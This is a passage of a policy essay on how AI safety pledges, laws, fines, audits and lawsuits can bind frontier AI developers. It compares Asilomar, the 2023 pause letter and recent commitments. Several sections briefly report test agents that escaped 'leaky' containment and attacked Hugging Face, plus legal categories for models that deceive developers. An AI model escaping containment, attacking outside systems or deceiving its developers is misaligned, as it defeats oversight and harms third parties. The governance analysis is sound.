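| Definite content | A containment level for each kind of experiment | Six months, but no measure of a model's power |
| Outside check | The institution's committee, then the NIH | None, though the signatories wanted one |
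| Cost of breach | Possible loss of grants | Criticism |
| Holder cannot cancel alone | Yes, only the NIH could change the guidelines | No lab had accepted anything to cancel |
| Standing to demand | The NIH | Nobody |

No leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, so it may have temporarily done part of what the signatories wanted, but on its own timetable. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new frontier developer, xAI, in July.

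Governments did not impose a pause either, but they did become more active. Schuett and colleagues list voluntary safety commitments by American developers, a British taskforce on frontier AI and a US executive order that imposed reporting requirements on models more advanced than any that existed at the time. The letter may have helped put the subject on their agenda, but its effect is hard to separate from the shock of GPT-4. The executive order came closest to a binding obligation because the companies could not cancel it, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

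The form of the request probably mattered too. The 2023 signatories asked the labs to stop, whereas the Asilomar participants had allowed most work to continue under graded precautions. Smithson (2013), in *Unknowns in Dual-Use Dilemmas*, explains why a choice between only two options is awkward. Suppose research is worth 1 if it goes ahead without misuse and 0 if it leads to misuse, while a ban would prevent misuse and be worth h. If p is the probability that no misuse will occur, allowing the research has an expected value of p, so a ban is better whenever p is less than h. Someone who would allow the research only at odds of at least ten to one against misuse must therefore set h at 10/11, or about 0.91, which means valuing a ban almost as highly as research that goes ahead without misuse.

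A third option removes this difficulty. In one of Smithson's examples, a ban is worth only 0.69, which represents serious damage to science. Regulated research is worth 0.99 without misuse and 0.1 with it. A person with these values would leave research unregulated only if the odds against misuse were better than ten to one, regulate it if the odds were between two and ten to one, and ban it if they were worse than two to one. She can be cautious without thinking that a ban would do little harm. A six-month pause is milder than a ban, but the letter offered no lesser duty that a lab director could accept at once if she thought even a pause was too great a sacrifice.

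### How much depended on who paid

Funding explains only part of the contrast between the biologists' moratorium of 1974 and the AI pause proposed in 2023. Most of the biologists relied on public grants, while the frontier labs relied on private capital, but the biologists appear to have kept to the moratorium before the NIH attached any condition to its grants. Their field was small, the moratorium delayed only certain experiments, and leading researchers had agreed to wait. Most of those who signed the 2023 letter would not have had to stop any work of their own. An AI pause would therefore have been harder to obtain than the biologists' moratorium even if the government had been funding the research.

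Money seems to matter more once the first agreement has to last and somebody wants to leave it. Cline had a grant to lose, while a company with the same ambitions did not. A funder's leverage depends on how badly the researcher needs the funder. In 1976 an American university that lost its NIH money could not easily replace it. A frontier developer that refused a government contract over its safety conditions might find private customers for the same model.

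The funder must also want to impose the condition. Investors in a frontier developer usually gain if it releases a successful model early, so they have less reason than the NIH had to insist on a delay. Public funders can also want research to go ahead. An NIH panel recommended the research on how influenza spreads, and a government that paid for frontier AI to stay ahead of other countries might press its labs to go faster. If such a government had received the 2023 letter, it could have used its grants to require a pause, but it might well have declined.

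People who do not fund research can bind those who carry it out. In February 1977, while Congress was debating what to do about private companies, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the NIH guidelines to all recombinant DNA work in the city, regardless of who funded it. The ordinance covered Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and any company that wanted to open a laboratory there.

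## Company pledges and the charge that nothing enforces them

The Cambridge ordinance bound Harvard and every private laboratory in the city, whether or not they agreed with it. Frontier developers wrote most of their safety promises themselves, and no court enforces those promises as such. One can criticize these voluntary commitments without assuming that the companies are lying.

Suppose the lab in the hospital case had publicly promised to test every model thoroughly for its ability to help attackers. When the head of product asks to stop after ten days, the lab decides whether ten days counts as thorough and what the public learns about the tests. If someone inside objects that ten days plainly isn't enough, the lab can reword the promise before the release. Its managers may have been sincere when they made the promise. But they can keep it for years while that is easy, then drop it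 when the hospital needs it most, in the week when a rival is about to release a better model.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because whoever can bind can also release, and so "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". An ordinary promise is different because only the person who received it can release the person who made it. But when a company makes a pledge to the public, it is unclear who could release the company, or who has a right to complain if the company releases itself.

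Critics add that pledges can delay legislation. A legislator who hears that the companies have already agreed to test their models has less reason to spend a year on a bill, and the companies know this. A weak pledge could therefore leave the public worse off than no pledge. This charge is harder to prove, because it depends on what the legislature would otherwise have done.

### An older complaint about principles

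The complaint goes back to the years before frontier AI, when many companies and governments were publishing ethical principles for AI. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt noted at least 84 such initiatives. Many of their principles resembled those of medical ethics, so he asked what makes principles work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they owe the patient a duty that their employer's profit does not override. They have a long professional history and tested ways of turning principles into decisions. They can also lose their licences for betraying a patient. Mittelstadt argued that AI development had no equivalent of any of these.

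Others spoke of "ethics washing", in which a company publishes principles to look responsible and keep regulators away. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the term in 2019 about guidelines he had helped write as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By his account, other members objected, and the final text included only "critical concerns".

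Part of this criticism is out of date. The 2019 principles mostly named values, such as fairness, so it was hard to tell when a company had broken them. Since 2023, developers have promised specific actions, sometimes with thresholds and deadlines. But AI companies still have no equivalent of a medical licence that they could lose for breaking their promises.

### Four pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would define the threshold at which a model's severe risks became intolerable and state what the company would do on reaching it. If no precaution could keep the risks below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the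 model. Each company sets its own threshold, so it decides how strict this limit is.

By the end of 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some were late; xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a rival's carelessness can now lead OpenAI to lower its own standard. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and first make sure it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

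Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, served as a model for many of these frameworks. The company promised to strengthen its precautions as its models became more capable, and to pause if the precautions fell behind. It dropped the promise to pause in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exempts the company in close races, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In place of the promise to pause, the new policy relies on safety roadmaps and reports about risk.

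The MisAnthropic signatories say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". That is unfair to the February change, which the company published and journalists reported at once, but it fits an earlier change better. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under a stricter security level, Anthropic narrowed that level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The narrower rule may have been more realistic, but a company that revises a standard just before it has to meet it can't expect outsiders to believe the standard constrains it.

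In September 2026, after Amodei argued for pacing the field, Anthropic and OpenAI made the third pledge, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The pledge's value depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they may publish findings the company dislikes, and what must happen when they find something wrong.

The White House accord of 29 September is the broadest of the four. Senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Under the terms quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended break-ins. An internal team and an independent outside auditor must each check that the monitoring works and report to an independent committee of the board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems.

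This is close to what Miller recommends, because it gives specific jobs to specific people. In the hospital case, an internal team with this remit should have noticed that the release committee's rule ignored missing tests. But as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire a different auditor to apply a different test.

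The signatories have since set some deadlines. They met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

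| Question | Seoul commitments | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Embedded evaluators | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named holder | Each signatory | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI | Six companies |
| Definite content | A framework by a set date, with thresholds of the company's choice | Roadmaps and risk reports; no pause without a significant lead | Partly; much depends on the terms of access | Four layers of control, with no common test |
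| Outside check | Anyone can read the frameworks, but not see whether the company follows them | Limited by what the company discloses | Yes, while the company admits them | An auditor whom the company hires |
| Cost of breach | Criticism | Criticism, discontent among staff | Criticism | Criticism, perhaps official displeasure |
| Holder cannot cancel alone | No | No | No | No |
| Standing to demand | Nobody in particular | The company's own board | Nobody in particular | A committee of the company's own board |

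All four pledges have a named party responsible for keeping them, which the 2023 pause letter lacked. The newer two also promise better outside checks than the Seoul commitments did. But every company can cancel its pledge alone, and the only people with clear standing to demand compliance, where there are any, sit on the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and he may be right, since a promise can create a moral duty even if nothing enforces it. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that he also told reporters the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Critics would accept both remarks as accurate, but they object to relying on moral duty and self-policing.

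The signatories of the accord also took a narrow view of their obligations. They declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and none of the four layers concerns the pace of the field. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which gives them an occasion to discuss pace, but a company could comply fully with the accord and still race as before.

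### What companies did with earlier promises

The accord is too new for anyone to measure compliance with it. The best evidence concerns eight earlier voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and reporting what their models can and cannot do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring guide for the commitments and used it to grade each company's public disclosures.

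OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

Wang and colleagues scored public disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well and says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unguarded. Some secrecy about security measures is sensible. The low scores show that the public could not tell whether 11 companies had kept their promise, not that those companies broke it. Companies with high scores might have tested their models even without a pledge, and nobody scored a comparable group of companies that had promised nothing.

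The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and might be expected to prefer low grades, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. In the summer 2025 edition, the panel judged seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got more than a D for its planning against existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The grades cover much that the companies never promised, so they do not strictly measure compliance. They are also more than a year old, and several companies have changed their policies since. They are still useful evidence that companies under the same competitive pressure behaved quite differently.

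In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. In May 2024, shortly after the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received anything near that share, according to people familiar with the matter. The promise was more definite than most because it named a figure. But only insiders could see how OpenAI used its computers, and they talked too late for the team to receive the promised share.

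### Promises about systems that might suffer

Some pledges are meant to protect the AI systems themselves, which would arguably have moral status if they could suffer. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, saw little reason to believe that any existing system was conscious. But several leading scientific theories suggest that developers could build a conscious system soon, and they might do so without meaning to. Butlin and Lappas therefore ask every organisation that does advanced AI research, including those with no interest in consciousness, to commit itself publicly to principles like these five:

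1. Give priority to research that helps to prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI systems, and to understand the benefits and risks of consciousness in AI.
2. Develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those aims, and only with effective ways of minimising the suffering they experience or cause.
3. Move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, under strict and transparent safety protocols and with advice from outside experts.
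4. Share knowledge with the public, researchers and authorities, but keep back what would help irresponsible people to build conscious systems that they might mistreat.
5. Avoid overconfident or misleading statements about understanding or creating conscious AI.

Metzinger, who complained of ethics washing in 2019, has argued for a much stricter measure, a global moratorium on research of this kind. Butlin and Lappas reply that a moratorium would not prevent conscious systems, because a company could create one while only trying to make its models more capable. They mention Perceiver, a 2021 design that unintentionally included some elements of a "global workspace", which one prominent theory takes to be the basis of consciousness. If developers can create a conscious system by accident, they need tests that would detect it, and only research can supply those tests.

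Butlin and Lappas expect that it will be difficult to hold a company to the principles once they become expensive. For example, a company may find signs of consciousness in a model it is about to sell, and giving them proper attention would delay the sale. They suggest that companies support independent bodies to audit their work, include the principles in staff assessments, and appoint non-executive directors to monitor compliance. An auditor could serve several competing companies so that it did not depend on any one of them. Butlin and Lappas admit that these measures may fail where the incentives are strong, and that legal intervention will probably become necessary. Conscium, a company that works on AI consciousness, funded Butlin's part of the research, and Lappas is affiliated with it, so the proposal for self-regulation comes partly from within the industry it would regulate.

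Outsiders can check the fifth principle fairly well. Butlin and Lappas give the example of a chatbot whose developer has made it insist that it could not be conscious, which anyone with an account could discover. The other four principles mostly govern what happens inside the company. A system that suffers during training cannot make a complaint that anyone could rely on, because its developer has shaped what it says about itself. Somebody else would need standing to act for it. The closest measure that Butlin and Lappas propose is a director with that task, though she would still answer to the company. They also mention that investors or other funders could require companies to follow the principles. That would be more binding, because the company would then owe the duty to somebody who could withhold money.

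### What a pledge can do without a court

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply to Hobbes that a public pledge binds a company to the people who make plans based on it. The philosopher T.M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that if you deliberately lead someone to count on your doing something, knowing that she wants this assurance, you owe it to her to do it unless she releases you. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had promised to pause has a complaint about the February change that a stranger doesn't have. So would a rival that slowed its own work because it expected Anthropic to do the same.

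This reply establishes that a pledge can create a moral duty to particular people, but it doesn't give them a way to enforce that duty. Even the moral claim is weaker if the company said from the start that it might revise the policy, because people can hardly say they relied on it never changing. They can still reasonably expect notice and reasons, so a change announced with an explanation is much better than one that outsiders discover for themselves.

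Pledges also give critics a specific standard to cite. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them. Without the commitments, the parliamentarians could still have argued that Google ought to be more open, but not that it had broken a promise.

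The disadvantage of relying on criticism to enforce pledges is that it falls hardest on the companies that promise the most. Critics can quote Anthropic's 2023 policy against its 2026 policy, but they cannot accuse a company of breaking a promise to pause if it never made one. If criticism is the only penalty, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. Critics could reduce this effect by holding every company to the standards they apply to the one with the best policy, as the Safety Index does when it grades all of them on the same indicators.

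The other main defence is that pledges supply wording for later laws. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is largely what the companies had promised in Seoul. The signatories of the White House accord wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Legislators find it easier to require what the leading companies already say they do, because those companies can't easily call it impossible. But a law based on a pledge may also copy its weaknesses, such as letting each company choose its own thresholds.

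It is unclear whether the accord has hastened or delayed legislation. In June 2026 Trump had ordered a voluntary system under which the government would scrutinise frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a shift towards a lighter approach at a time of mounting calls for regulation. That looks like the delay the critics predicted. But this administration might not have supported a binding law anyway, in which case the accord delayed nothing. A better test will be what the six companies do when a legislator proposes to make the four layers compulsory.

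### Staff, press and public as enforcers

If courts cannot enforce a pledge, perhaps employees can, because they know what the company does and the company needs them. Google's staff tried this in 2018, when several thousand of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, less than seven years after staff pressure had secured it.

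Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of such efforts and attributed their successes to AI researchers' coherent shared culture and to employers' competition for a small supply of talent, which gave employers reason to take threats to leave seriously. Both conditions are now less secure. Coxon and the colleagues who answered him agreed about the danger but not about whether to stay. The Future of Life Institute reported in its newsletter that, by its own count, more than 1,300 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don’t want a pause". They want their companies to have the option of one later.

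The supply of talent may change faster. If leading companies soon automate AI research, as those signatories thought they might, a lab will need its researchers less each year, and a strike that could stop a training run today may later only inconvenience the company. Staff who intend to enforce a pledge would do better to secure a more durable safeguard while they still have leverage, such as a charter rule that management cannot change alone.

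Employees can enforce a pledge if they want the company to keep it, but they also have interests of their own, so nothing guarantees that they will. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and within five days the company had agreed to reinstate him. Many of them stood to gain from a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt, though they may also have believed that the board had acted badly. Either way, they used their power against the body whose job was to hold the chief executive to the company's mission.

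Journalists and the public depend on company staff for information. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of frontier companies warned that their employers could not be relied on to share what they knew about their systems' risks, and called for better whistleblower protection, as Computer Weekly reported. Weeks earlier, Kelsey Piper of *Vox* had revealed the terms on which OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it. OpenAI released most of them from those promises within days. Press attention quickly changes a practice that a company is ashamed of and can drop at little expense. It is less reliable against a decision to shorten a test, which costs money to reverse and which few people hear about.

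Workers who lose their jobs to AI are a much larger group than lab staff and might succeed where lab staff cannot. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose using these workers' anger. They are responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who suggested that safety advocates should let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban on advanced AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for so uncertain a benefit. Accidents are also unpredictable, companies can dismiss a small one as a fixable fault, and a very dangerous system might give no warning.

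They argue that job losses are harder to explain away. If AI displaced workers rapidly in many countries at once, unions and small businesses would have a common grievance, and labour movements could press governments across borders to adopt and enforce a ban. Slower displacement would weaken that pressure, because some workers would find new jobs, governments would placate others with concessions, and the rest might blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that advocates of a ban may have to tolerate or even encourage rapid automation in the short run, and oppose measures that soften it.

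The paper acknowledges that mass unemployment could produce authoritarian governments, worsen relations between countries, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. It argues that business ethics ordinarily permits firms to replace workers with machines, so allowing this is less objectionable than allowing accidents. That argument covers a firm that automates to cut costs, but it is less convincing for a campaigner who wants people to lose their jobs so that they will be angry enough to support her. The plan also needs some people to speed up automation while others organise those who lose their jobs, and the paper concedes that this could backfire if the public found out.

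Even if the plan worked, it would not enforce company pledges. Workers who have lost their jobs want their jobs back or an income, and a government might satisfy them with a tax on automation while labs kept training more capable models for their own use. Sterri and Skjelbred give reasons to think the wider public can force governments to act, but only after AI has hurt very many people. People will not protest because a developer tested a model for ten days instead of six weeks. Realistically, only a few insiders and the journalists they trust can still hold companies to pledges of that kind.

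### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October, two weeks after the White House accord, about 400 scientists from 34 countries argued in an open letter that voluntary industry commitments are not enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI methods, were among them. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want an international body to set standards for containment, the measures that stop a model under test from reaching outside systems. They also want developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from external networks at first, and under independent oversight.

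The body would also keep a register of security incidents. The signatories want developers to report every containment failure, and they want the body to eventually publish those reports (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, *BetaKit*). This would address a weakness of all four pledges, which leave outsiders dependent on what the company chooses to disclose. David Lie of the University of Toronto, one of the signatories, told *BetaKit* that they had drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security.

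The idea already had some support in the industry. In July, 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reported that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had called for an international standards body, and that Altman and Musk had endorsed it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has proposed a "technology stability board" with some of the same functions. But if companies could ignore a standards body's advice, they would be no more constrained than they are now. The scientists themselves have to rely on goodwill for now, because they ask developers to adopt strict containment immediately while governments work out something more formal.

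Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. The reason may be his view, which CNA reports alongside the news, that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to humanity's existence. He had explained this view two weeks earlier in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents that broke into Hugging Face did what people had asked, but the enclosures meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

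LeCun may be right about what went wrong in July, although he now runs an AI company, AMI Labs, and Sterri and Skjelbred predicted that people who profit from AI would describe accidents as fixable faults. If he is right, that is hardly an objection to the scientists' main request, because a common standard for containment is a remedy for bad engineering. Engineers have standards for boilers and bridges even though neither threatens human extinction. LeCun also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, which, if true, is a strong reason to want someone other than the labs to check their work.

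## What laws, audits and liability add

At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for answers about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He said that companies developing frontier models have "a moral and legal responsibility" not to carry out or enable cyberattacks (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The subpoena requires OpenAI to respond, whereas the company could have ignored moral criticism. Moral and legal responsibility don't cover the same conduct, though, and the laws written specifically for frontier AI leave out much of what critics demand of the labs.

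### Statutes for frontier AI

| Law | Who owes the duty | Main duties | Who checks | Largest fine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that supply such models in the EU, with more duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Document the model; if it poses systemic risk, test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
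| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

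The European law reaches furthest. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is capable enough to create systemic risk (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The Commission can demand documents, examine the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Commission's code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, but the law still applies to Meta.

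SB 53 turns a large developer's own promises into duties by letting the attorney general sue if it doesn't follow its safety framework. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it argued that mandatory safeguards would stop rivals from rolling back their safety commitments to gain an edge, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The law only partly prevents this, because a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it meets this requirement.

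SB 53 also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that shut down one hospital and killed three patients would not qualify. Loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody. It might still have been reportable under the category for models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that.

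Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. None of the three laws in the table limits the pace of the field, obliges a lab to respond to a rival's offer to slow down, or protects an AI system for its own sake. They regulate what each company does by itself, so they don't cover the duties that the labs could only meet together. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave enforcement to the state, and the patients in the hospital case could not sue under either.

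### What a fine changes

Suppose a frontier developer has a turnover of €30 billion a year. The most the Commission can fine it is 3 per cent of that, or €900 million. If the company has a one-in-four chance of being caught and would then pay the maximum, the expected cost of breaking the rules is €225 million.

Now suppose the company can release a model about a month earlier by cutting its tests from six weeks to ten days. Its sales are normally €2.5 billion a month. If the new model raises sales by a fifth while no competitor has one as good, it sells €500 million more. If half of that is profit, the company gains €250 million, which is €25 million more than the expected fine, so a company that cares only about money will cut the tests.

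These figures are invented, and small changes reverse the result. If the model raised sales by only a tenth, the gain would be €125 million and the fine would deter. With the original gain, the fine deters once the chance of detection passes about 28 per cent (250 divided by 900). But if an early release secures customers worth €1 billion, the fine wouldn't deter even if detection were certain. Fines are therefore least effective when the race is closest and a month's lead is worth most. The Commission may also impose less than the maximum, and half the maximum would halve the expected cost.

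The power to withdraw a model may matter more than the fine. Suppose the Commission catches the company and, besides fining it, takes the model off the market for two months, which costs the company another €500 million in profit. The expected cost of cutting the tests is then a quarter of €1.4 billion, or €350 million, so the company does better to finish them. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is hardly any evidence of how often it will use them.

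The American fines are tiny by comparison. The same company takes in more than $1 million every 20 minutes, and a one-in-four chance of a $1 million fine for a single violation has an expected cost of $250,000. If SB 53 deters such a company, it must do so mostly through publicity, fear of other lawsuits and the company's own staff. Employees can more easily refuse a manager's request to break the law than a request to bend company policy.

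### Who does the checking

A regulator is unlikely to detect a skipped test unless someone with access to the company checks. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Two other Californian measures deal with outside certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, was to create a public register of AI auditors and protect auditors' employees who reported misconduct.

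A certificate that helps in court is valuable, and a company will want to buy it from the least strict certifier. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, an American think tank, made a similar complaint about a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, under which evaluators would need no government licence. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his prediction that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available". Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that companies could pay their evaluators directly, but not according to the results. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator who writes an unfavourable one may still lose next year's contract. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the evaluator itself and charging the company.

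### Suing after the harm

A court can also hold a developer liable under laws written long before frontier AI. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the community) and violations of California's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, the company had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The California Department of Justice's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

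Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because OpenAI would lose whatever it had gained, the sum grows with the incentive to take the risk. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends largely on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $2,500 if the court counted the attack as a single violation, but $2.5 billion if OpenAI had misled a million users about safety and the court counted each of them.

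Bonta says OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive. A company that misleads the public about keeping its voluntary commitments may therefore break consumer protection law.

Other states asked for more. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October, and Arkansas has asked the court to halt "testing of advanced AI models" until adequate safeguards exist, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Florida sued in June and asked in September for an order to stop the company's development work while the case continued (The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, citing Politico). Such an order would be a binding pause, which the signatories of the 2023 letter never got, but it would apply only to OpenAI, and its rivals could continue their work.

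OpenAI's spokesman replied to California that the suit appeared to single out his company over a problem that every major lab has identified. That would be a weak defence in a negligence case, because common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a whole industry can be careless. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American decision about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force in the United States, since a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

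Judge Learned Hand, who decided the tugboat case, later put the comparison into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose finishing the tests in the hospital case would have cost €2 million in staff and computers and prevented a one-in-ten chance of €50 million in damage. The expected loss is €5 million, which is more than the burden, so cutting the tests was negligent. If the developer may also count the €250 million in profit it would have lost by waiting as part of the burden, cutting the tests was not negligent. A court should be reluctant to allow that, because a company could then justify any risk to strangers by showing that it was profitable enough.

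A victim who sues for negligence has to prove what caused the harm, often with documents that only the company has. The European Commission proposed a directive to make this proof easier for people harmed by AI, but abandoned it in early 2025. A separate EU directive on product liability, which member states had to bring into force by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving fault.

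When several parties cause a single, indivisible harm, many courts hold them jointly and severally liable. The victim can then recover the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can ask the others to contribute. This protects the victim if one of the wrongdoers has no money. The rule resembles Zimmerman's view that each person who helps push a boulder off a cliff is responsible for all of the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his.

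A developer whose model helped criminals attack a hospital might therefore have to pay for damage the criminals mostly caused, since they are unlikely to have the money. Some places have limited the rule. Since 1986, California has applied it only to economic losses, such as medical bills, and not to pain and suffering. The rule also does not make the rival in the hospital case liable, because the rival harmed nobody, even though it too cut its tests short in the race.

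### Making rivals pay for one another's disasters

In 2025 Ben Gil Friedman, an American law student, proposed shared residual liability for frontier AI companies in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the other frontier companies would together have to cover the rest.

Nobody can collect more from a company than it has. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and an AI system might help somebody release a worse virus. Suppose a company can pay at most €100 billion, and its next model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing €1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion, but the company's expected payment is only €100 million. The company would therefore lose money by spending €300 million on a precaution that removes the risk, even though the precaution would prevent more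 than three times that much in expected damage.

If four rivals could also pay €100 billion each and had to help cover the shortfall, each would have an expected cost of €100 million. The five companies together would have an expected cost of €500 million, so the precaution would be worth its price to the industry. The rivals could contribute €200 million of that price and still expect to save money. If the worst happened anyway, the victims would receive half of what they had lost instead of a tenth.

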